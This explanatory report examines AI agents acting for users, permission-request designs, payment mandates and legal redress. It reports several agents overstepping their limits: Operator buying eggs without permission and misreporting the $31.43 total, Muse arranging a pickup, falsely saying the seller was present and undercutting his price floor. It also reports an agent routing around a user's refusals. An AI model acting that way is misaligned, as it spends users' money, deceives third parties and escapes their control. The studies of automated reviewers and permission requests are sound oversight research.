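
### How Operator came to buy the eggs

Geoffrey Fowler's account of the egg purchase, The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), shows errors at several of these steps. Fowler asked for "the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator found a dozen for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler let it add more eggs to check the final price. He had only given it permission to fill a basket, but Operator moved to another service, Instacart, and paid.

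The eggs there cost $13.19. Delivery, service and bag fees added $12.24, and Operator selected a $3 tip and a $3 priority fee, for a total of $31.43. Operator then reported the total to Fowler as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page obscured some of the fees.

If Operator had asked for confirmation as OpenAI intended, it might have asked Fowler to approve a price that was $11.75 too low. Operator made a similar mistake with Fowler's internet bill, where it missed a minus sign and reported a plan that cost $13 less per month as one that cost $13. A confirmation should take the total directly from the shop's checkout, because the agent may have misread the page.

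OpenAI has admitted the missing confirmation Fowler reported was a mistake, though one order can't show how often this happened. The company promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. Its later agent mode in ChatGPT is also trained to refuse bank transfers, according to AARP.

In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced an Instacart app inside ChatGPT, where users can fill a basket and check out without leaving the chat. A purpose-built connection should read prices more reliably than an agent that clicks through a web page, but the assistant still needs to ask the user before paying.

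### What "Allow Always" covered

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed on a price, gave a buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup, but Robb was out when the buyer came.

The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. and messaged several times. At 9:27 Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!" The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. These times come from a message Muse sent Robb afterwards, which Robb published and Constantin describes.

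At first the two sides disagreed about permission. David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, wrote that the company had investigated similar reports and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked about this sale until the buyer had arrived. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, fairly concluded at the time that neither account showed whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

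Meta's review later found "no breach of privacy controls", according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Robb had given Muse a pickup address and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. After reviewing the activity with Meta, he said he learned that this permission covered a reply template containing the address.

Whether the earlier permission covered what Muse did depends on the action:

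- Sending replies. Robb had clearly allowed this.
- Giving out the address. The setting allowed it, but Robb hadn't realised that it did.
- Accepting the offer and arranging the visit. Nothing in the software stopped Muse, but Robb expected it to check with him first. Meta's statement that Muse checks before sensitive actions gave him some reason to.
- Telling the buyer that Robb was there. Permission to send replies is hardly permission to send false ones.

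Singleton and Robb can therefore both be right. The controls seem to have worked as Meta built them, but the permission was much wider than the seller understood. A seller who knew that "Allow Always" could bring a stranger to the door might well have chosen differently, so choosing it was weak consent to the pickup.

Robb says that Meta plans to make the prompt clearer. It would be better to split the permission as well, so that Muse could answer questions about the keyboard without approval but need it before revealing an address, accepting a price or agreeing on a time. Robb eventually set such a rule himself by telling Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking.

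While handling another item, Muse seems to have suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. This second error is easier to classify. It was overreach because it contradicted an explicit limit. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Meta acknowledged the error.

Another complaint about Muse came from Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc. Magazine, who reported that it watched notifications on his Mac, including messages, without being given that specific access. Meta's spokesperson said that a user has to turn on two separate permissions first, but Aten said he hadn't granted them. An outsider can't tell who is right without the records from Aten's computer.

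### How a payment protocol records approval

The central question in both the Operator and Muse disputes was what the user had authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a set of technical rules for recording this authorisation in a form that shops and payment companies can check. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two linked documents called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, and the Payment Mandate covers the payment.

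Eco, a payments vendor, summarises the procedure when the user is present:

1. The agent prepares both mandates for a checkout that the shop has created.
2. It passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that no AI agent controls, which shows them to the user and collects a signature.
3. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the signed Payment Mandate and releases a credential for this payment. The card network checks the mandate too, if there is one.
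4. The shop confirms that the Checkout Mandate matches the checkout it created, then starts the payment.
5. The shop and its payment processor issue receipts.

The second step is the confirmation Fowler needed, because the agent can't skip it or substitute its own reading of the price. Payment requires a credential, which requires a signature.

When the user is absent, the agent relies on an "open" mandate that the user signed earlier. According to Eco, the mandate can set a budget, a price range, permitted shops and cards, dates, and how often the agent may buy. Other companies' systems can check these limits, whereas only Muse could enforce Robb's instruction about a minimum price.

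These protections don't help if the agent can pay another way. An agent that controls a browser can still press the ordinary "buy" button in an account with a saved card, as Operator did. To prevent this, either the user has to remove the saved cards, or the shop has to recognise agents and require a mandate from them.

### What the record proves in a dispute

Suppose a customer signs an open mandate that lets an agent spend up to $35 per order at one grocery service in December. A week later she asks it to find the cheapest dozen eggs she can have delivered. The agent buys a dozen for $31.43, and she disputes the charge.

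| Question | What the mandates and receipts show |
|---|---|
| Did she authorise the agent to spend money there? | Yes, she signed the mandate |
| Was the order within her limits? | Yes, the shop, date and amount all fit |
| Did the shop charge the price it had offered? | Yes, if the receipt matches the checkout |
| Did she want a purchase this time, or only a price? | Not shown |
| Were these the cheapest eggs? | Not shown |
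| Did she understand the mandate when she signed it? | Not shown |

The record is strong evidence for the shop, which kept to the terms it received. But the customer's complaint is about her request, which may be recorded only in the agent provider's logs.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, illustrates the same gap with an agent that buys a shirt after the user has told it not to. The retailer can show the order, the agent's provider the instruction, and the payment service the charge. All three records may be accurate, yet nothing links the charge to the task. The agent may still hold a valid access token, a digital pass that the user approved weeks earlier, and the retailer sees only that token.

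Luitel proposes turning each request into limits that other systems can enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The user approves the limits before the agent starts, and the systems check them before each action. This would have prevented both the shirt and egg purchases. But it adds a question to every task, and a hurried user may approve limits that misstate the request, leaving a convincing record that they agreed to something they never wanted.

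The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for a user to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct the government's standards institute to identify or develop ways to verify that a user authorized an agent. According to Luitel, the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence from the request to the final charge.

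AP2 doesn't determine who pays, either. Its stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks "establish accountability and liability". Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, an unofficial summary of the first version, describes an example table that separates wrong items the user approved from those the user didn't. Liability would normally fall on a user, a shop or a card issuer, and on the agent only if it made an important decision wrongly. In that case the agent's provider would presumably have to pay, since software has no money, but a provider outside the card network may not have agreed to do so.

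### Who pays for an unwanted order

American card rules protect people against unauthorised charges, a narrower category than unwanted ones. Federal law caps a credit cardholder's liability at $50 if someone uses the card without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit. Under a separate rule for debit cards, if a customer gives someone else the means to pay, the bank can generally treat payments by that person as authorised until the customer tells it to stop.

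These rules were written with people in mind, and they fit AI agents awkwardly. The likely results are:

- If a criminal takes over the account or the card, the bank bears most of the loss, provided the customer reports it in time.
- If the shop sends the wrong item or nothing at all, the customer can dispute the charge as a billing error, normally within 60 days of the statement.
- If the user let the agent buy things and it misunderstood, the user probably pays unless the shop accepts a return.
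- If the user let the agent search but not buy, the answer is uncertain. Fowler never authorised a purchase, but he gave Operator his logins, Instacart had no obvious way to tell the difference, and he received the eggs.

Large banks take the same view of the third case. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that in autumn 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, ING and others advised customers to be careful about the permissions they give shopping agents, and warned that customers may have to pay for a misunderstanding. The banks have an interest in this view, since otherwise they or the shops would often have to pay. It also puts the loss on customers, who are the least able to prevent it because they can't test or repair the agent.

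American Express is the only credit card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI agents, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026. If its losses from this coverage are small, other issuers may find it hard to justify refusing to offer it.

In the EU and the UK, a consumer can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whose mistake the order was. A buyer could return a shirt, perhaps at their own expense, but not eggs, because the right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly. The United States has no general federal right to return online purchases.

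Kiplinger reports advice from Aaron Painter, whose company sells identity checks and so has a financial interest in the subject. He suggests giving agents read-only access, or a separate bank account with a small balance, and turning on instant alerts. If something goes wrong, the user should contact the bank quickly, dispute the charge in writing, cut off the agent's access and keep screenshots.

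The small balance is the best of these, because it limits the loss whatever the agent does. But money leaves a bank account immediately, while a credit card customer can withhold a disputed amount during the investigation. A credit card number with a low spending limit would provide both protections. Read-only access prevents purchases but doesn't protect privacy. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card can read its whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen.

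In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (2026), which enforces consumer law, has told businesses that they are responsible for what their AI agents do, just as they are for their staff, even if another company supplied the software. It also advised them to monitor their agents and fix problems quickly. This advice is most useful to a customer whom a shop's agent has misled or wrongly refused a refund. It is less clear how far it helps when the customer's own agent made the mistake, although the company that provides that agent is also selling a service to a consumer.

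### Suspending a courier's account

Delivery platforms also act automatically against couriers. A courier who loses access to the app can lose their job, and the platform making the decision has an interest in ending disputes cheaply.

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has ruled twice on automated decisions about couriers at Foodinho, which runs the delivery service Glovo in Italy. In 2021 it fined Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because couriers had no proper way to get a person to review these decisions, including those that excluded them from work.

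The second case followed the death in October 2022 of Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old courier who had a road accident during a delivery in Florence. Foodinho's system then sent a message that his account had been deactivated for breaching the terms and conditions. The system had no information about the accident and treated the undelivered order as misconduct, and nobody checked before the message went out.

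In November 2024, the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. It found that the company used automated systems to score couriers and assign orders without giving them the required means to have a person intervene, state their view and contest a decision. The Garante also banned further use of couriers' facial-recognition data and ordered the company to change the messages it sends when it blocks or deactivates an account.

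A person who looked at Galassi's case would at least have had a reason to try calling him before sending the message. Better wording alone wouldn't have prevented it. The second fine came more than three years after the first, which suggests that a €2.6 million fine and an order to improve weren't enough to give couriers a review process that worked.

### Human decisions under the Platform Work Directive

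The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than a right to complain. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. It covers self-employed couriers as well as employees, and sets several duties for platforms:

- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.
- If an automated system supported the decision, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day it takes effect.
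- The worker can discuss the decision with a contact person and ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks.
- If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

The first duty matters most because it brings in a person before the suspension rather than after it. A courier who earns €80 a day, six days a week, would lose €960 during a two-week review, and the directive doesn't require the platform to restore the account while the review is under way.

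Some suspensions are urgent, for example when a stranger seems to be using a courier's account, but a member of staff can check these within minutes, and delivery companies already have staff on duty while couriers are working. Requiring this check is expensive mainly for platforms that suspend many people, which are also the platforms that most need it.

Ensuring that human review is meaningful is harder, because a person can approve a list of suspensions as quickly as Cigna's doctors reportedly signed denials. Courts may disregard approval that is only a formality. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was not much more than symbolic when the ride-hailing company Uber deactivated drivers for suspected fraud. The directive does require reviewers to have the competence, training and authority to overrule the system, and it protects them from dismissal for doing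 so.

### Suspending customers

The directive doesn't protect customers, and platforms may suspend them for claiming too many refunds. Some claims are fraudulent, but a simple limit also catches unlucky people. Suppose 3% of orders arrive with something missing, and a platform suspends anyone who reports a problem with three or more of their last 20 orders. If the errors are random, about 2,100 of every 100,000 honest customers will reach the limit. Customers of a careless local shop would reach it far more often and be suspended for the shop's mistakes.

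Most people can order elsewhere, so losing an account usually does less harm to a customer than to a courier. But the loss can be serious for someone who can't leave home and has only one delivery service nearby. A platform can protect itself with a smaller step that still lets the person order, such as asking for a photo with the next claim or pausing automatic refunds. If it still wants to close the account, someone should first check whether the missing items came from the same shop.

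## Asking for permission in a way that works

Meta's agent Muse asked the keyboard seller for permission to send messages, but he didn't realise that "Allow Always" also covered sharing his address. Other requests fail because people have stopped reading them, or because a rule set in advance doesn't fit a later case.

### Three designs and how each fails

| Design | Steps | Burden on the user | Typical failure |
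|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | The agent proposes an action and waits, and the user allows or refuses it | Grows with every action | The user approves without reading |
| Automatic review | A second model compares the proposed action with the user's request, and the software then runs it, blocks it or asks the user | Small unless the model refers many cases | The model takes a vague request as permission |
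| Rules in advance | The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and the software applies the rules | Setting up the rules, then answering every "ask" | The rule is too broad, or it leaves the decision for later |

Many products combine these designs. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen used per-action approval, 14 let users write rules, and none relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. They took this as evidence that people are indispensable. Their argument is weaker now because in August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code, its agent for programmers.

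Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this review works. Actions such as reading files or editing the current project run immediately. A model checks everything else against a list of dangerous actions and what the user has asked for. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

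In an early test, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

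Users may also not know that a model is deciding for them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without the user's approval even when set to "Needs approval". The only way to prevent this was to block the email tool completely.

### An experiment with one simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared the three designs among 113 American adults who didn't work in the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, travel planning and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport.

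The other seven were overreach. The assistant proposed them itself, and Yan spread them through the day without marking them:

- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- buying a $25 airport lounge pass
- reading private messages

One group approved or refused all 18 actions. For the second group, a model had sorted the actions beforehand, letting eight required actions run and referring the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

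| | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when the software asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Participants completed 94.1% of the required actions with per-action approval and 96.9% with automatic review. Completion was also high with rules. The rules reduced the number of requests, but the time they saved compared with per-action approval was small enough to be due to chance.

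After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person got through. The gap between rules and automatic review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Why the rules didn't help

The 35 people in the third group set 140 rules, and 114 of these were "ask". An "ask" rule brings back per-action approval for that type of action.

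The group faced 245 instances of overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 through. The remaining 199 led to requests for permission, and people approved 133 of those. If they had approved only 40%, as the per-action group did, about 61% of overreach would have been blocked, almost exactly the same share as with per-action approval. So the rules did worse because people approved a larger share of the requests they received.

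It isn't clear why. Anyone who chose "never" for private data saw no requests about it, so the people left to answer were more permissive, which may explain the difference there. But this can't explain the result for the lounge pass. Of the 31 people who saw that request, 19 approved it. Even if the four who didn't see it had all refused, the rate would be 54%, against 32% in the per-action group. Perhaps people assumed that their rules had already filtered out anything bad, but Yan didn't ask them.

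Firmer rules would have worked better in at least one category. All the private-data actions that day were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the required tasks. Only ten of the 35 people chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". But they couldn't have known in advance that all these actions would be overreach, and in other categories "never" rules blocked 11 required actions.

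Approving an extra action isn't always a mistake. A person who reads a request for $12 travel insurance and wants the insurance has authorised it, even though it wasn't part of the task. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, which seems harmless. But participants also approved 24 of 56 requests for actions they had said beforehand an assistant should never take.

We also can't conclude much about automatic review in general from the experiment, because the model could only allow an action or refer it to a person. It referred all seven cases of overreach, and people then approved almost half of them. If it had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 required actions, including the airport ride.

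The study was also limited to one short session, with nobody's own money or messages at risk in any of the three groups. Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, although the results were similar when those participants were excluded. A real product would make further errors when sorting actions into categories. With a sorter Yan built, a "never" rule would have failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

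People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a company can't use users' satisfaction to show that its permission system protects them.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. The company had earlier reported 93%.

A high approval rate may only mean that most requests are harmless, and the same applies to clinicians who rarely overrule an insurer's software. OpenAI reports that the automatic reviewer in its coding agent Codex approves about 99% of the actions it checks, and fatigue can't explain that rate because the reviewer is software.

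Planting a bad request gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

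People refused only six commands that the reviewer allowed. Requiring both checks would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, which is very little added protection for the extra clicking.

Anthropic has an interest in showing that its automatic review works. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Even so, 13.6% is low enough that asking for approval of each action looks like a poor main safeguard for an agent that asks dozens of times a day.

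Tired users also switch the requests off. Anthropic found that 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a standing rule that let the agent run practically any code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions run without a request. In 31, a request appeared but didn't explain what would happen to the files.

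### Allowed by the software, but not intended

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues studied how software practitioners handle these requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see how common the interview findings were. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a fast agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the true rates of carelessness may well be higher.

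Their attention does seem to recover when a request is unusual. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so for unexpected requests. This is a reason to ask rarely, so that a request stands out.

Several interviewees described agents that stayed within their permissions but did things nobody wanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. The software didn't stop it because the permission covered the whole workspace, and only the request specified the project. Narrower access would have helped here, but access can't always match a request exactly, since an agent that needs a saved card to buy milk can also use it to buy wine.

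Refusals can be just as ambiguous. Another interviewee refused several requests while an agent was fixing a bug. The agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. Users often want the agent to look for another route, and OpenAI instructs Codex to respond to a refusal by finding a "materially safer path" or by stopping to ask. But a person who refuses to let an agent read a password file may be ruling out only that file, or any method that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say which they mean.

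### What the request should say

A request for permission can be accurate and still leave out what the user needs to know. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks normal, but sending the file would break the user's instruction.

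*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of permission request on cases like this. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each kind of request, made 12 decisions each. Half of the proposed actions were unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
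| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last version, the user read a statement that the attachment came from the raw invoices and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The statement didn't cover whether this broke the rules. The user could open the log entries it was based on.

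Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from stating the consequence may be due to chance, because the adjusted difference from the log was 7.9 points and its interval included zero. Stating the consequence also didn't help when the problem depended on several earlier steps. In those cases, seven of 30 unsafe actions got through with each version.

The better requests take about twice as long as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 18 requests would take ten minutes, compared with less than two and a half minutes for the per-action group in Yan's simulated day. People won't spend 33 seconds on every calendar entry, so a designer who wants informative requests has to ask much less often.

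### A procedure for asking

The label at the end of each step shows how well research supports it.

1. Decide the clear cases without asking. Let the agent compare prices freely, and block anything the user never wants. When a user chooses "ask", show examples of what will come back as a request, as Yan suggests. (Evidence that frequent requests lose attention and that "ask" rules settle little. Judgement about which cases are clear.)
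2. Ask just before the step that is hard to undo. *Magentic-UI* (2025), an agent system designed for human supervision, requires approval before the agent makes a purchase, sends an email or submits a form. On a long task, add an earlier check where a mistake would spoil the later steps. Seven of the eight people in a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues disliked confirming only at the end. (Evidence about what people prefer. Judgement that it prevents more harm.)
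3. Repeat the user's instruction, then state the consequence, the recipient and whether the action can be undone. Take these facts from the software's records instead of the agent's account. If the price or recipient changes after approval, ask again. (Evidence for showing the instruction and exact details, weaker evidence for a single statement of the consequence, and judgement for the rest.)
4. Offer two refusals, one for this action and one for the whole approach. The software should enforce the second for the rest of the task. (Judgement, prompted by interviews.)
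5. Limit the purpose, the amount and the time. (Judgement.)
6. Let permissions expire, and let users withdraw them earlier. (Judgement about a documented problem.)

A spending limit needs a purpose as well as an amount. In Yan's simulated day, a limit of $30 per purchase would have blocked the $35 ride that the user needed and allowed both the insurance and the lounge pass. Permission to spend up to $40 on a ride to the airport would have allowed the ride and blocked the other two. A request for permission also needs a time limit. If the user doesn't answer before the price or delivery slot changes, the agent should not buy.

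Expiry matters because permissions tend to accumulate. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw its access to a folder. New sessions started without access, but old ones still had it when reopened. Of the 21 research proposals they reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Permission to buy groceries could end when the order arrives, or after a month if the order is weekly. Very short periods would bring back the constant requests.

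Researchers disagree somewhat about whether software should learn from repeated approvals. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the software could offer a rule for that person. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may only show that the user is tired or in a hurry. An offer is safer than a rule the software adopts by itself, but a tired user may accept the offer too. It would be better to make the offer after the task and to show the rule's limits and end date.

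*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a way to reuse approvals without making them broader. When a user approves an action, the software records where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and whether the agent will read, change or delete something. A later action runs without asking the user again only if it stays within all four limits. Permission to read a folder wouldn't cover sending its contents to a website, and a user's "never" rule overrides any approval.

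### Two requests for the same eggs

Suppose OpenAI's Operator had stopped before buying Geoffrey Fowler's eggs. A poor request would be:

> The assistant wants to continue on Instacart.
>
> Allow / Always allow / Deny

Fowler might reasonably have allowed this, since he wanted the agent to keep looking for prices. The word "Continue" doesn't show that the next click spends money, and "Always allow" could cover every later order. In the student study by Pochampally and colleagues, the agent's interface similarly didn't make clear when an action would take effect outside the chat.

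A better request uses the real prices from that order, with an invented card number and delivery time:

> You asked for: the cheapest dozen eggs that can be delivered.
>
> This will place an order. Instacart will charge $31.43 to your card ending in 4821 and deliver to your home today between 4 and 5 p.m.
>
> Eggs $13.19, fees $12.24, tip $3.00, priority delivery $3.00.
>
> Instacart may not refund the order once a shopper has started it.
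>
> Buy this once / Don't buy this / Only compare prices, don't buy anything

The first two lines show Fowler that a search has turned into a purchase. The price breakdown shows that the eggs are less than half the total and that he could drop the priority fee. The second button rejects this order but lets the agent propose another. The third button rejects the order and also stops the agent from trying a different shop. The software should enforce this by blocking checkout until he changes his mind. The refund line should appear only if it matches the shop's actual terms.

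Nobody has tested this request. An agent company could test it by planting purchases that contradict the user's instructions and counting how many people approve them. The planted purchases should be rare. Half of the actions in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, which probably kept people more alert than they would be after 50 ordinary grocery orders.

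## Putting mistakes right and assigning responsibility

A clearer request might have stopped Operator from buying the eggs, but it can't help a caller blocked by a filter or a courier suspended by a platform. Some mistakes will get through any safeguard, and the people affected then need a way to undo the damage and find out who has to pay for it.

### Six steps after a wrongful intervention

| Step | What the person needs | How it fails |
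|---|---|---|
| Notice | To learn quickly that the system acted, and how to object | The action leaves no trace, so nobody complains |
| Record | What the system did, which data it used and who permitted it | Each company holds one part, or the log leaves out the reason |
| Reversal | An end to the harm while the dispute continues | The account stays closed during the review |
| Review | A person who looks at the facts and can change the result | The reviewer sees only the system's score, or has seconds to decide |
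| Compensation | Money for losses that nobody can reverse | The loss is too small to sue over, or the law doesn't cover it |
| Correction | A fix for everyone with the same problem | The company helps the person who complained and leaves the fault in place |

If an automatic action is easy and safe to reverse, it should usually be reversed before it is reviewed. A phone can let a disputed number ring again at once and block it later if the caller turns out to be a scammer. Reopening an account that a thief may have taken over is riskier, so someone should review the case first.

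A company that confirms one mistake should look for others with the same cause, reverse them and tell the people affected. Companies probably neglect this more than any other step in correcting mistakes. If a faulty filter wrongly blocks 50,000 callers, 1% of them complain, and the company unblocks only those 500, the other 49,500 stay blocked.

### The EU's right to contest automated decisions

The closest thing to a general right of redress is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*, a commentary by the law firm Matheson, lists three exceptions: the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or a law authorises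 it. A company that relies on consent or a contract must let the person give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

Two court rulings have made the article more useful. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks, which then decide whether to lend. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the score itself counts as an automated decision if banks give it a determining role. By the same reasoning, a contractor that rates phone numbers could be making the decision if a phone company routinely follows its ratings and the effect on the caller is serious enough.

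In the second case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must explain which of her data it used, how it used them, and what procedure it actually applied. It may also be appropriate to explain how different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

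This is close to the record that a wronged person needs. For example, a suspended courier could learn that an undelivered order triggered the suspension and that an accident report would have prevented it.

But Article 22 doesn't cover many everyday mistakes. EU regulators' guidelines require the effect to be more than trivial, according to Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*. One blocked call would rarely qualify, though months of blocked calls from a sick parent might. The GDPR also protects only people, so a credit union whose fraud warnings don't get through can't use it. Companies normally have a month to answer a request, which is a long time for someone who can't work or call home.

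### When a human reviewer counts

A decision falls outside Article 22 if a person is meaningfully involved in it, so companies have a reason to add a human reviewer. The EU guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports similar guidance from July 2025, which requires reviewers to look beyond the algorithm's inputs. In Sebastian Galassi's case, Foodinho's system lacked the essential fact, which was his accident.

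The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, warns that just including a human reviewer is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes. It blames poor implementation and reviewers' lack of control over the system (EDPS, 2025). Regulators could test these reviewers with planted mistakes, as they could test an insurer's clinicians.

Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025 as part of a wider simplification of digital law. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise between national governments appeared to remove the proposed changes to the article's structure. The governments agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament's position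 only in February. The existing article applies until the governments and Parliament agree.

### Looser rules in Britain and narrower ones in California

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 of the GDPR. The main restriction now covers significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, a company can generally let software decide, but it must tell the person and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, confirms that these rules apply only to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Britain therefore relies more on redress afterwards, which makes it more important that the redress works.

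California's privacy regulator has written rules for software that replaces human decisions about finance, housing, education, work or health care. From January 1, 2027, businesses that already use such software must notify people beforehand, explain its use on request and generally let them opt out. A business can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The rules don't apply to most small businesses, and the underlying privacy law exempts much of the medical and financial data that federal law covers. The rules may therefore not cover an insurer's refusal to pay for care, even though they include health care decisions.

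### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep logs, and suspend it if they have reason to think it creates a risk. Article 86 gives people affected by some decisions a right to an explanation.

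Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026 for listed sensitive uses, including hiring and credit scoring, but the EU postponed that date to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the date for AI in certain regulated products to 2 August 2028. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to national authorities that weren't ready.

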